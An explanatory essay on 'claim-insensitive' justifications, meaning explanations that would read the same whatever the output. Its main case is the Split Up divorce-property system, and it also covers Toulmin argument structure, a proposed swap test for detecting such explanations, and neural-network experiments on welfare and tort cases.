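# Claim-Insensitive Explanations: Justifications That Stay the Same Whatever the Conclusion

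## The parts of a justification, and when it ignores its conclusion

A claim-insensitive explanation would have read the same if the conclusion it supports had been different. This fault occurs in decision-support systems, which are software that advises a person who still makes the decision. A judge or mediator who gets such advice usually wants reasons for it, partly to decide whether to follow it. Reasons that would have been the same whatever the advice may not help much with that.

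Suppose a program recommends that the husband in a couple divorcing in Australia get 65% of the property, and when the user asks why, it displays the line "Past contributions are rewarded." The line is true, since Australian law does take account of what each spouse put into the marriage, but the program would have displayed the same line for the same couple under a figure of 50%. The user hasn't learned why the figure was 65% rather than 50%, though the line may feel like an answer. Zeleznikow and Stranieri (1997) give the 65% figure and the wording as an example in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*, which describes Split Up, their program for Australian family law.

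### Toulmin's layout

The divorce advice follows a layout for arguments that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), where he illustrated it with an example about a man called Harry. Toulmin wanted to describe how people defend an assertion when someone challenges it, and he thought formal logic was a poor guide to this. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on his model, present the layout as a series of questions from a challenger, each calling for a different part of the argument.

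| Part | Challenger's question | Harry | The divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | (the assertion itself) | Harry is a British subject | The husband is likely to receive 65% of the property |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda | He contributed much more than the wife; their future needs are similar; the marriage is of average wealth |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | A man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject | Past contributions are rewarded; future needs count if significant |
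| Backing | Why do you think that? | The British Nationality Acts | Section 79(4) of the Family Law Act 1975; the case of Noel v Noel |

The data are the facts of the case, the warrant is the general statement that justifies the step from those facts to the claim, and the backing is the authority for the warrant. Toulmin also allowed for hedges such as "presumably" and for exceptions. *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) quotes two exceptions to the Bermuda rule, which fails if neither of Harry's parents had British nationality or if Harry has since changed his own.

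In this layout, the two arguments look equally well supported because each has facts, a rule and a statute. The difference shows only when someone changes the top row and leaves the rest alone.

### The definition

Write $x$ for the facts of a case, $y$ for the system's output, and $E(x, y)$ for the explanation that the system attaches to that output in that case. The explanation is claim-insensitive between two possible outputs $y$ and $y'$ when

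$$E(x, y) = E(x, y'), \qquad y \neq y'.$$

If this holds for every pair of outputs the system could give, then $E$ depends only on $x$. Someone who knew the facts and had the system's stock of phrases could have written the explanation before the program computed anything. The text's appearance under a figure of 65% is therefore no evidence for 65%. It can support the figure only through what a reader can work out from the text itself, which varies widely between kinds of decision.

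The same $x$ appears on both sides of the equation, and this is the easiest part to get wrong. A comparison between different inputs can't separate an explanation that follows the output from one that merely repeats the facts. Suppose someone checks the divorce program by running two couples through it. The program gives the first husband 65% and explains that he contributed much more than his wife. It gives the second 50% and explains that the spouses contributed about the same. The couples' data differ, so the explanations would have differed even if the program had given both husbands 65%.

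Ordinary use doesn't show whether an explanation depends on its conclusion, because each set of facts produces only one output and one explanation. To see $E(x, y')$, someone has to keep the case $x$ fixed and force a different output $y'$ (the "swap test").

Counterfactual explanations, which are popular in explainable AI research, also involve imagining a different outcome. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes them as identifying the smallest change in the input that would have led to another result. The definition above instead keeps the facts fixed and changes only the output.

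The fault has a strict form, in which nothing in the text changes, and a partial form, in which only the stated result changes. For example, "The husband should receive 65% because past contributions are rewarded" becomes "The husband should receive 50% because past contributions are rewarded." The two texts differ, so the equation fails, but their reasons are the same. Detecting the partial form requires blanking out the result in both texts before comparing them. Any program that inserts a figure into a standard sentence will produce the partial form. Rewording the figure as "nearly two thirds" or "half" doesn't fix the fault, since it still only states the result.

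Because the definition compares outputs in pairs, an explanation can be sensitive to big differences and insensitive to small ones. A program might display "he contributed much more" for every figure from 60% to 75% and something else below that. Its explanations would then distinguish 65% from 40% but not from 70%. Small differences matter when dividing property, since five percentage points of an $800,000 pool is $40,000.

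### Generality is not the fault

Every warrant is general, so generality alone can't be what is wrong with "Past contributions are rewarded." Toulmin asked for "general, hypothetical statements, which can act as bridges" between data and claim. Hitchcock points out that the Bermuda rule covers Jane, Sarah, George and Sam as well as Harry.

Toulmin gave no argument for this requirement. Hitchcock, drawing on Toulmin's hints, argues that a person must be able to justify the warrant independently of the case at hand, and can do so only if the warrant doesn't refer to that case. No statute mentions Harry, so no statute could support a warrant that mentioned only him. Justifications also normally rely on general rules in practice, so an explanation that quotes one is not unusual. Hitchcock drew 50 arguments at random from English-language books in a university library, and in 49 of them he easily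 found a generalisation that covered the step from grounds to claim.

According to Hitchcock and Verheij's summary of her essay, Lilian Bermejo-Luque reads Toulmin differently, taking a warrant to be a particular conditional: if these data, then this claim. On her reading, the divorce warrant would be "if he contributed much more, their needs are similar and the marriage is of average wealth, then he gets 65%". Swapping in 50% would change the warrant too, but only its number, so this is still the partial form.

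The data and warrant in Harry's case leave less room for the opposite claim than those in the husband's case. With the claim reversed, Harry's argument reads, "Harry is not a British subject. He was born in Bermuda, and a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject." Any reader can see that something is wrong. A defender could repair the argument by adding that both of Harry's parents were foreigners, but then the explanation would have changed along with the claim, as it should. A program that displayed the same text about Bermuda under either answer would be as claim-insensitive as the divorce program. It would do less harm, because the reader could work out the right answer from the text and notice the mismatch.

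Suppose the justification for the husband's share reads, "He is likely to receive 60%. He contributed much more than the wife, and past contributions are rewarded." This reads naturally, and it still would if the figure were 70%. At 50%, a careful reader might pause over "much more" and then suppose that some other factor had evened things out. At 20%, the text would look absurd. So the warrant excludes some results, but it leaves a wide range within which readers wouldn't notice if one figure were swapped for another.

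The band is built into the law, because the Family Law Act lists factors for the judge to consider without specifying their weights or how to combine them. Zeleznikow (2005), in *Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment*, borrows the name "shopping list acts" for such statutes. He writes that under them, two decision-makers can interpret the facts in the same way, apply identical rules, and still reach different outcomes that are both legally valid. Australia's High Court accepted much the same in *Norbis v Norbis* (1986), a dispute over property on divorce. Brennan J wrote that the room for reasonable disagreement is "wide indeed" when there are several factors and the community's standards don't clearly fix their weights. He added that appeal courts will not interfere within that room. So inside the band, the reader has no contradiction to spot, and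 a higher court will often leave the figure alone.

Human judges write sentences of this kind too. In one case that reached the High Court of Australia, the magistrate had split a couple's assets 57.5% to 42.5% based on their contributions, and explained that the division would cater for the needs of both and was therefore just and equitable. That sentence would fit a 55% to 45% split equally well. But it comes at paragraph 163 of the magistrate's reasons, and one general sentence doesn't make a whole judgment claim-insensitive. The comparison should cover the complete explanation, which is claim-sensitive if any part of its reasoning would have had to change for a different conclusion.

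### The missing part

In *Argumentation structures that integrate dialectical and non-dialectical reasoning*, Stranieri, Zeleznikow and Yearwood (2001) observe that Toulmin's warrant is ambiguous. It can serve as a rule of inference or as a reason why some fact is relevant. Their example is "most Italians are Catholic". This lets us infer that Mario, an Italian, is probably Catholic, and it also explains why anyone would mention that he is Italian.

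In the Harry example, the warrant both explains why the fact is relevant and justifies inferring the conclusion from it. In Split Up's example, the warrant "past contributions are rewarded" explains why contributions are relevant, but it isn't enough to reach the figure of 65%. That figure came from a neural network, a program that had learned from past cases how judges weighed the factors.

Stranieri and colleagues therefore split the warrant in two in their revised scheme and added a "claim value reason", which is a reason for reaching a particular value rather than the other possible values. To use invented facts, the reason for the divorcing husband's share might be that he gets more than half because he owned the house before the marriage, and less than three quarters because the marriage lasted twenty years and the house rose in value during it. This reason would not fit a conclusion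 that he gets 50%.

A related kind of explanation is the contrastive explanation, which tells the reader why this result came about instead of a named alternative. Prajescu and Confalonieri note that people who ask "why did X happen?" typically mean "why X instead of Y?", where Y is the outcome they expected but didn't mention. A wife who expected half the property and asks why she will get 35% wants to know why she won't get half. A statement that contributions matter doesn't tell her that.

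### Faults that are easy to confuse with this one

An explanation can go wrong in other ways, and some of them travel together with claim-insensitivity often enough to blur into it.

Claim-sensitivity is most likely to be confused with faithfulness, which means correctly reporting what produced the output. "A neural network computed this figure from the answers you entered" may be faithful, but it would be the same for any figure. An explanation can also be claim-sensitive but unfaithful. For example, a program might say that the husband gets 65% rather than 50% because he put an inheritance into the house. He did, and the explanation would have been different at 50%. But the network had no input for inheritances and calculated 65% from the length of the marriage and the spouses' incomes.

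In the Split Up papers, Zeleznikow and Stranieri state that their explanations are independent of the inferencing method used to produce the claim. This concerns whether an explanation is faithful to the method, and doesn't by itself make the explanation independent of the claim. A person could write a good claim value reason for a number produced by a network nobody can inspect.

A circular explanation assumes what it is meant to support. "He should get 65% because he contributed more, and his 65% share shows that he contributed more" is circular. It is also sensitive to its claim, because if the claim were 50%, the explanation would have to say that the contributions were equal. "Past contributions are rewarded" is insensitive to the claim, since it would stay the same at 50%. But it isn't circular, because it rests on a statute that doesn't depend on this husband getting 65%.

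The closest concept is the placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains no information, such as "he should get 65% because a percentage has to be set". Psychologists have run experiments on how people respond to such explanations. A placebic explanation is claim-insensitive, at least in the partial form, because text with no information can't support 65 over 50. But a claim-insensitive explanation isn't always placebic. The contributions line is claim-insensitive, yet it informs a user who didn't know that Australian courts consider contributions.

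A false explanation is easier to distinguish from a claim-insensitive one. Suppose the program explains that the husband gets 65% rather than 50% because he paid the deposit on the house, when the wife's parents actually paid it. That explanation is false but claim-sensitive. It is arguably more useful to the wife than the line about contributions, which is true and so gives her nothing to dispute.

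### Over-reliance, and what the reader still gets

The practical worry behind all this is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when the advice is wrong. It should be measured by the share of wrong advice a person accepts, because the overall acceptance rate doesn't separate right advice from wrong. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two lawyers each accept 80. The first accepts the 80 right ones, while the second accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Their overall acceptance rates are identical, but the first lawyer accepted none of the 20 wrong recommendations and the second accepted 80% of them.

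When a program gives a wrong figure, a claim-insensitive explanation is worded exactly as it would have been for the right one. A lawyer who finds the explanation reassuring therefore can't use it to notice the error. Whether lawyers do find such text reassuring doesn't follow from the definition and has to be tested by experiment.

The word "wrong" also needs care where the law permits a range of results. Zeleznikow and Stranieri counted a difference of five percentage points from the judge's figure as a minor error and a difference of 20 points as a real one, but they conceded that any cut-off is subjective.

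The contributions line is still useful, because it shows the reader which factors the law makes relevant and, by omission, which ones it doesn't. Stranieri and colleagues give the wife's hair colour as an example of a factor with no statute or precedent behind it. The data that come with the line are useful too, because a husband who reads that he contributed "much more" can check whether the program has his contributions right. According to Zeleznikow and Stranieri, most of the judges, mediators and lawyers who tested Split Up singled out its chart of relevant factors as a source of knowledge about how to reach such decisions systematically. This is the developers' own report and they give no numbers, but it is believable, since a bare list in a statute doesn't show how the factors relate to each other.

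What counts as relevant can also change, so even an experienced reader may need to be told. Stranieri and colleagues report that Australian judges resisted considering domestic violence in property cases for years, until a few accepted it and higher courts confirmed that it was relevant. Some judges then considered it under past contributions and others under the victim's future needs. Since 10 June 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department, the Family Law Act has listed the economic effect of family violence, where relevant, among the factors courts consider in a property settlement. A lawyer who learned the subject in the 1990s would learn something from an explanation that mentioned this factor, even if the explanation would have mentioned it whatever the percentage awarded.

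## Split Up: a divorce-property system with fixed reasons

In November 1991, Justice Graham of the Family Court of Australia asked Zeleznikow and Stranieri for a program that would model how judges divide property under the Family Law Act 1975. They hesitated because they thought the Act gave judges too much discretion for a program to capture. They continued to think this about disputes over children, where the court had to put the child's welfare first and neither parliament nor the courts had clearly defined what that meant. Property looked more manageable because judges had established ways of dividing it. Zeleznikow and Stranieri wrote about the resulting program, Split Up, for decades, so readers can trace how its explanations came to be independent of its answers.

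### What the program works out, and for whom

Zeleznikow's 2005 paper breaks the judge's work into five steps. The judge finds out what the couple own, values it, decides which assets to divide (the "common pool"), decides what percentage each spouse gets, and makes an order that achieves this. Split Up covers the third and fourth steps.

According to the family lawyers who advised the team, choosing the common pool involves little discretion, so rules could handle it. Renata Alexander, who had over twenty years' experience with the Legal Aid Commission of Victoria, drew her side of a conversation with an imaginary client as 51 diagrams over thirteen one-hour sessions. The percentage was harder, because experts can't easily put numbers on the weights that the Act leaves open. We are concerned with the explanations for the percentage.

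Stranieri and Zeleznikow (1998), in *Split up*, list the users as judges and registrars of the Family Court, mediators and lawyers, who all "rely on effective explanations". In 2001, however, Stranieri and colleagues described the users as non-experts who needed the program to prompt them for every relevant fact. Zeleznikow (2019), in *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology*, describes a web version that informed divorcing people of their rights and helped them start negotiating. The quality of the explanation matters more for these users, because a judge can compare a figure of 65% with cases she remembers, while a husband at home probably has little to go on except the text.

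### Thirty-five small arguments

The team wanted a neural network to learn from past judgments how judges weighed the factors. They started with 400 unreported judgments, but many were unsuitable because they also involved custody of children, which left 103. By the usual rule of thumb, a single network with that many factors would have needed tens of thousands of cases. The team read the 103 judgments and manually recorded the facts and the percentage awarded. The cases were decided in 1993, and most came from the court's Southern registry. Zeleznikow and Stranieri warned that the program therefore modelled the thinking of judges in Melbourne, who they thought were less conservative than those in outlying states.

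To learn from so few cases, the developers split the task into 35 smaller ones and laid out each as a Toulmin argument. The claim of one argument becomes data for the next. The data for the last argument are the husband's past contributions compared with the wife's, his future needs compared with hers, and the wealth of the marriage. The comparison of past contributions is itself the claim of an earlier argument, whose data are direct contributions, indirect contributions, homemaking and the length of the marriage. Split Up infers some of the 35 claims with rules that experts supplied, and the others with small neural networks.

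Three published accounts of Split Up all give 35 arguments, but their other counts differ slightly. Zeleznikow and Stranieri give 99 relevant factors and 21 networks, so rules handle the other 14 arguments. Stranieri and colleagues give 103 variables, 20 networks and 15 rule sets. Zeleznikow's 2019 account gives 94 variables and 20 networks. These differences don't affect how the explanations work.

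The network for the final percentage has 15 inputs, 12 intermediate units and 13 outputs. The inputs represent five possible values for each of the three data items, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible combinations. For contributions, the values run from "much more" than the wife through "about the same" to "far less". The team had only 103 cases, so at least 22 combinations had no example, and the network has to generalise to them from the others. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs come close to what the judges awarded. Those weights encode whatever the network has learned about judges' habits, in a form that no lawyer could read.

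In Split Up, experts said which facts mattered and why, and past cases supplied the weights. The explanations draw only on what the experts said.

### How the user gets an explanation

When the program gives a result, the user can question it, and hypertext links lead from each part of the argument to the next. For Zeleznikow and Stranieri's 65% example, the exchange would go like this:

1. The network produces the figure of 65%.
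2. The user questions this, and the program displays the three data items.
3. If the user doubts one of these, say that the husband contributed "much more" than his wife, the program moves to the argument that produced it. There the user reads that he contributed much more directly, much more indirectly, and about the same to the home.
4. If the user accepts the data but questions the rationale, the program displays the warrant.
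5. If that isn't enough, the program adds the backing.

This is a sensible way to organise a conversation. A user who thinks the program has the facts wrong can trace the mistake down through the tree without reading a statute. But a user who accepts the facts and wants to know why they lead to 65% gets only the last two steps. Readers can run the swap test on those two steps by hand.

| Part | As published | First swap | Second swap |
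|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| Data | Contributed much more; similar needs; average wealth | The same | The same |
| Warrant | Past contributions are rewarded; future needs count if significant | The same | The same |
| Backing | Section 79(4); *Noel v Noel* | The same | The same |

If the program gave the husband 40%, a careful reader should object that he contributed much more and still gets the smaller share, but nothing in the program's text would prompt that objection.

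The 50% version is easier to accept partly because the published example has a gap. The data include the wealth of the marriage, but neither sentence of the warrant mentions wealth or shows how it affects the split. A reader puzzled by an equal split could therefore suppose that average wealth had lowered the husband's share, while a reader given a 65% share could suppose that it had raised the share from 60%.

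The argument one level down, about contributions, is slightly better. Its warrant, that direct, indirect and homemaker contributions have equal weight, is at least a statement about how to combine the facts. Suppose "much more" scores 2, "more" scores 1 and "about the same" scores 0. The husband's three contributions then average (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.33, which is closer to "more" than to the published claim of "much more". This doesn't prove the claim wrong, because the five labels may not be evenly spaced and the example leaves out the length of the marriage. But a reader can at least use this warrant to question the claim with a calculation, which isn't possible with "past contributions are rewarded".

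### Why the wording stays the same

Even with a neural network, the developers could have avoided this by having experts write a separate text for each of the 13 possible percentages and programming Split Up to display the matching one. Instead, they asked the experts which facts were relevant to each argument and used the cases to determine how much each fact counted. Nobody on the project had to state why a particular set of facts should lead to 65% rather than 60%. Only the network's weights reflected that, so an explanation assembled from the experts' statements couldn't include it.

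Zeleznikow and Stranieri presented the separation as a strength, and it does let a developer replace the inference method without rewriting the text. Experts can also check a fixed stock of sentences once, before anyone uses the program. When the law changed, the developers could revise only the affected arguments. Zeleznikow describes doing this in 2003, when he and experts from Victoria Legal Aid changed the tree to reflect, among other things, judges' tendency to treat domestic abuse as a negative contribution to the marriage.

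The 1997 paper doesn't state outright that the warrant for the percentage can never vary with the figure. In a later model, Stranieri and colleagues are clearer about when the reasons are written. They distinguish two levels of argument. A *generic* argument is a template that names the claim and data variables and lists their possible values without choosing any. It already contains the reasons why each data item is relevant and the backing for those reasons. It also lists methods that could produce the claim, without committing to one. A particular person or program creates an *actual* argument by filling in the template with values for the facts, a chosen method and a value for the claim.

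Zeleznikow's 2005 diagram of the percentage argument looks much like such a template. The claim is that the husband will probably get "P per cent" of the assets, and X, Y and Z stand in for his contributions, his resources and the wealth of the marriage. The reasons are already complete. Section 79(4) makes contributions relevant, section 75(2) makes resources relevant, and two precedents make wealth relevant. In the definition's notation, the developers had finished writing $E$ before $y$ was filled in.

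The diagram also has a second group of reasons, meant to justify using a neural network. One is that the network learned from 103 unreported cases, and another is that its training followed a proven learning rule. These statements may help a user decide whether to trust the program in general, but they would be just as true under any value of P.

This is deliberate at the generic level, because Stranieri and colleagues wanted templates that everyone in a field could share, including people who disagree about the result. A husband's lawyer who argues for 65% and a wife's lawyer who argues for 50% should both be able to start from the same template, so its reasons can't favour either figure. That works for organising a debate, and for Embrace, a refugee-law system built on the same model, which leaves the conclusion to a human decision-maker. It becomes a problem when a program picks a figure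 itself and then offers the shared reasons as its explanation.

The 2001 model does have a slot for a reason that depends on the result, called the claim value reason, but it belongs to the actual argument and someone has to supply it each time. When Zeleznikow listed the parts of a Split Up explanation in 2019, he named the data items, the reasons for relevance and the backings, but not a claim value reason. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 2001 paper uses the term "claim-insensitive" or warns that users might over-rely on explanations of this kind.

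### Wrong figures with the same reasons

How much this matters depends partly on how often the figure is wrong. Each network has a row of outputs, one for each possible answer, and Zeleznikow and Stranieri measured the error as the number of positions between the network's choice and the judge's. If a network with five outputs picks the first and the right answer was the fifth, the error is 4. If it picks two at once, they take the average, so picking the second and third when the answer was the third counts as an error of 0.5.

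For the final percentage, the outputs near the middle go up in fives (50, 55, 60, 65). An error of 3 there is 15 percentage points, the difference between the published 65% and the 50% in the first swap above. The developers regarded an error of 3 as significant for most of their networks.

They used fivefold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the cases, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every case has had a turn. Their results for the last network and two of the networks below it were:

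| Network | Error above 0.5 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage split | 31% | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| Relative contributions | 27% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Relative needs | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In roughly one case in eight, the network's percentage split was off by more than two positions, which near the middle of the range means more than ten percentage points. This is respectable for a network that learned from so few cases, and some of the "errors" may be figures that a different judge would have chosen. But the errors are frequent enough that a user would want a way to tell the good figures from the bad.

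Error rates in real use would probably have been higher. The developers stopped training a network once errors of 3 or more had fallen to 3% of cases, because further training risked overfitting, where a network does well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. The 3% in the last column may therefore mostly reflect the stopping rule. Zeleznikow (2023), in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, adds that the team rejected cases that stopped the networks from learning. Family Court judges later told the team that these cases came from a "rogue judge" who often contradicted colleagues. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to model typical judges, but a divorcing couple could still have come before the rogue judge. Errors can also accumulate, because the last network takes its inputs from arguments lower in the tree. The table doesn't show this, since it gives the error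 of each network on its own.

The explanation can help a user catch a mistaken data item, but not a mistake in the weighing. Suppose all three data items are right, but the last network weighs them badly and gives 50% where a judge would have given 65%. The warrant and backing are also correct as statements of Australian law. Every sentence in the explanation is then true, so checking it would not reveal that the figure is 15 percentage points too low.

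The program could also be run on cases it wasn't designed for. In July 1996, London's *Daily Telegraph* asked Zeleznikow to try Split Up on the divorce of Prince Charles and Princess Diana. As Zeleznikow tells it, he said he couldn't give an accurate answer because the couple didn't live in Australia, their marriage was unlike the ordinary ones in the training data, and nobody knew what they owned. The journalists only wanted an interesting article, so he ran the program on their estimates for the publicity. It classified Diana as a single mother who had lost her job, and its suggested split gave her 70%. Judging by the published design, a request for the rationale would have produced the usual explanation about contributions and needs, with an Australian statute as the authority.

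### The defence from legal realism

Zeleznikow and Stranieri openly acknowledged that Split Up justified its answers differently from how it reached them. They defended this by citing legal realism, which holds that judges decide for reasons that may not appear in their written judgments. In the version they adopted, the judge reaches a decision that reflects her own biases and then finds a legal rule to justify it. They note that Family Court judges didn't have to give reasons until 1990. If judges decide first and justify afterwards, then a program that does the same models them accurately. Zeleznikow wrote in 2019 that Split Up's explanations come "after the event, in legal realist traditions". In 2023, he wrote that the team had "rationalized an explanation" once they were confident of the answer.

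This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the explanations are unfaithful. Suppose a judge settles on 65% for the husband by instinct, then reviews the evidence and notices that he paid off the mortgage alone. She didn't use that fact to reach the figure, but it does support giving him more than half, and the wife's lawyer can argue about whether it justifies as much as 65%.

This story is a much weaker defence of claim-insensitive explanations, because the judge already knows her conclusion when she looks for reasons and can look for ones that support 65% in particular. In this respect, Split Up does the opposite of what legal realists think judges do. Its reasons come from experts who worded them with no conclusion in front of them, and the program displays them after it has reached one.

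The realists also give justification a purpose that Split Up's text can't serve. In his 2005 paper, Zeleznikow cites Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, for the view that judges may invoke rules after reaching a decision to ensure that it is just, moral and legally correct. On that view, writing the reasons is a kind of check, because a judge who finds that she can't justify 65% might change the figure. The check works only if there are some figures she can't justify. Split Up will attach its reasons to any of its 13 outputs, so the attempt at justification can never fail.

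A realist might answer that real judges aren't this conscientious, and that many judgments contain reasons that would fit several results. That may well be true, but then the judges' reasons have the same fault, and copying them reproduces it. Lawyers might find a program's output more familiar if it resembles a judgment, but the resemblance doesn't give them any more information about why the figure is 65%. A husband using Split Up also has to decide whether to believe the figure and needs reasons that help him do that, whereas a husband who loses in court must obey the order or appeal, whatever he thinks of the reasons.

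### What the trials with lawyers measured

Zeleznikow and Stranieri also report that the system as a whole impressed their legal testers, but they don't describe the tests. They mention that twelve family lawyers were trying out the program in 1997 and supplying details of negotiated cases. The aim was to find out whether negotiated settlements differ from court decisions, which doesn't bear on the explanations.

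Zeleznikow's 2023 paper gives more detail on another trial, in which eight specialist family-law solicitors analysed three invented cases. In two of the cases, their predictions were compatible with Split Up's, and he reports that the explanations were also similar.

The third case involved a couple who paid staff to do the housework. Four of the solicitors, like Split Up, took this to mean that the spouses had contributed equally to the home. The other four found that improbable and, despite the evidence, credited most of the homemaking to the spouse without a paid job. This disagreement was about a data item, so Split Up's style of explanation would have handled it well. A solicitor from the second group could have traced the figure back to "about the same to the home" and seen that she disagreed with the program about that item.

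The trial gives some evidence that Split Up's predictions were sensible, though three cases is very few. The similarity of the explanations is harder to interpret. Zeleznikow doesn't say how anyone measured it, and solicitors who predicted 65% and 50% might both have mentioned that courts reward past contributions. Both explanations would then resemble Split Up's, whatever percentage it had given. Zeleznikow doesn't report that the team changed the percentage to see whether the explanations changed too, which they would have had to do to learn whether the explanations depended on it.

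The trial also could not measure over-reliance. The solicitors made their own predictions, which the researchers compared with the program's. As Zeleznikow describes it, nobody gave them a wrong figure with a plausible explanation and asked whether they would advise a client to accept it. He concedes in the same paper that empirical work on the explanations given by Split Up and two later legal systems is limited.

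## Testing whether an explanation changes with the output

The swap test requires little more than access to the program. Split Up's developers could have run it at any time, and the system's fixed warrants would have failed. Language models would mostly pass because they write new reasons for every answer. But passing is much weaker evidence about an explanation than failing.

### The procedure

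1. Choose a case and keep its facts fixed.
2. List the outputs the system could give.
3. Force each output in turn, by overwriting the system's own result before it produces the explanation.
4. Generate the explanation for each forced output.
5. Blank out the stated output, however it is worded.
6. Compare the remaining texts, pair by pair.
7. Give a reader the case and one blanked explanation, and ask which output it belongs to.

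Step 7 is included because texts can differ only in ways that don't help a reader. Suppose a program wrote "in all the circumstances" under 50% and "having regard to all the circumstances" under 65%. The program would pass step 6 because the texts differ, but a reader could only guess which phrase went with which figure.

If there are $n$ outputs and the tester uses each equally often, a reader who ignores the explanation and guesses will be right $1/n$ of the time. Knowing the law doesn't help her, because the case is the same every time. Any reliable improvement on $1/n$ must come from the explanation.

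A model grader could replace the human reader, but the tester should hide anything that hints at the output. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that irrelevant labels bias such graders' explanations towards those labels. If the system's wording varies from run to run, the tester also needs several explanations of the *same* output to see how much they differ. Otherwise ordinary rewording would look like sensitivity to the output.

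A refusal to justify an output counts as a change in the explanation. If a program displays a reason when its output is 65% but "no justification found" when its output is 40%, its explanation depends on the output in one of the most helpful ways.

The test is quick to run on a system like Split Up. The last argument has 125 combinations of data and 13 possible percentages, so a complete run needs 1,625 explanations, which a computer could generate and compare in seconds. Getting access is harder, because usually only the developer can overwrite the output. Anyone can try a version of the test on a language model by supplying an answer and asking for reasons, though the model might have given different reasons for an answer it produced itself.

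### A worked example

Suppose a program advises on disputes over rental deposits. A tenant has left a stain on a six-year-old carpet that should have lasted eight years, and a new carpet costs $800. The program can advise the landlord to keep nothing, $200 (for the quarter of the carpet's life that remained) or $800. Here are three ways of writing its explanations:

| Forced output | One text | Two texts | Three texts |
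|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Tenants pay for damage beyond fair wear and tear | The stain is fair wear and tear | The stain is fair wear and tear |
| $200 | The same | The stain is damage | The stain is damage, and the carpet's age reduces the bill |
| $800 | The same | The stain is damage | The stain is damage, and the carpet's age does not reduce the bill |
| Reader's expected score | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

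If all three figures come with the same text, the reader has to guess which figure it explains. If $0 has its own text and the other two figures share one, she is always right about $0 and right half the time about the others, which averages to 2/3. If each figure has its own text, she can work out the figure from the facts.

The same comparison can be put in terms of information. Write $Y$ for the forced output, $E$ for the blanked explanation and $H$ for uncertainty measured in bits. The explanation's information about the output, for a given case $x$, is

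$$I(E;Y \mid x) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid E, x).$$

When three outputs are equally likely, there are $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty about which one was given. An explanation with the same text for all three removes none of it. If two outputs share a text and the third has its own, one bit remains two thirds of the time, or 0.67 bits on average, so the explanation removes about 0.92 bits. A different text for each output removes all 1.58 bits.

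None of these numbers depends on which deduction is right. The three-text program gets full marks even though it describes the same stain as "wear and tear" or "damage" depending on the deduction it is given to justify. Anyone who saw all three texts would notice the contradiction, but a landlord using the program sees only one of them.

### A correct rule that the network doesn't use

An unfaithful explanation can still pass the swap test. Testing for faithfulness means changing the facts and watching the output.

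Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this with an invented welfare benefit, so that he would know the correct rule. The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant must:

- be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men)
- have paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
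- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within a set distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond it if an out-patient.

He generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the claimants were eligible. The rest fell into six equal groups, each designed to fail one particular condition, with the other facts set at random. He trained three neural networks of different depths, which correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases.

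Bench-Capon then took claimants who met every other condition for the pensioners' benefit and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks treated them as eligible at every age. The deepest network applied an age threshold, but it was far too low, and the gap between its thresholds for men and women was 15 years instead of five. Distance did not affect the decisions of any of the three networks.

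The high scores came from the way Bench-Capon had generated the cases. A network that applied only four of the six conditions would still reach about 99% accuracy. Of the 1,200 ineligible claimants, 800 fail one of those four conditions by design. The other 400 fail one of the two missing conditions by design, but their remaining facts are random, so about half of them also fail any given one of the four by chance. The four conditions therefore exclude another 200, 100, 50 and 25 claimants in turn, which leaves 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on claimants who failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

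An explanation added to one of these networks could list the six conditions and cite the regulations. For an eligible woman of 70, every sentence in it would be true, including those about the law. But the network would have given the same answer if she had been 30. The explanation could even be claim-sensitive, if it named a failed condition whenever the output was "not eligible".

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, training each network 50 times. They also built separate test sets in which eligibility depended on a single condition. Their results for the simplest network were:

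| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, failing one or more conditions | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, failing one or more conditions | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, failing exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

More data of the same kind helped a little, but choosing the right training cases helped far more, as Bench-Capon had also found. After he retrained his networks on single-failure cases, they got the five-year gap between men's and women's pension ages right, though they still set both ages 15 years too low. Their scores on the original test hardly changed, so ordinary accuracy did not show the improvement.

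Steging and colleagues found a similar gap in real law. Dutch tort law makes a person pay for harm only if several conditions hold, including that the act can be imputed to them. After training on 500 cases, networks scored 98–99% on ordinary tests. But when the act could not be imputed to the person and everything else pointed to liability, the deepest network still predicted a duty to pay in 87.5% of cases.

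Methods other than neural networks also have this problem. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, describes later projects that reused the welfare cases. One produced readable rules that were highly accurate but left out contributions. In another, an expert explained why the program had got certain cases wrong, and after six explanations its rules were nearly perfect.

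All these tests rely on someone knowing the correct rule. Bench-Capon stressed this, since nobody would have thought to plot age against eligibility without knowing that age should matter. When property is divided on divorce, no one can write down the right percentage for a test case. A tester could lengthen the marriage and check that the percentage changes, but how much it should change is a matter of discretion.

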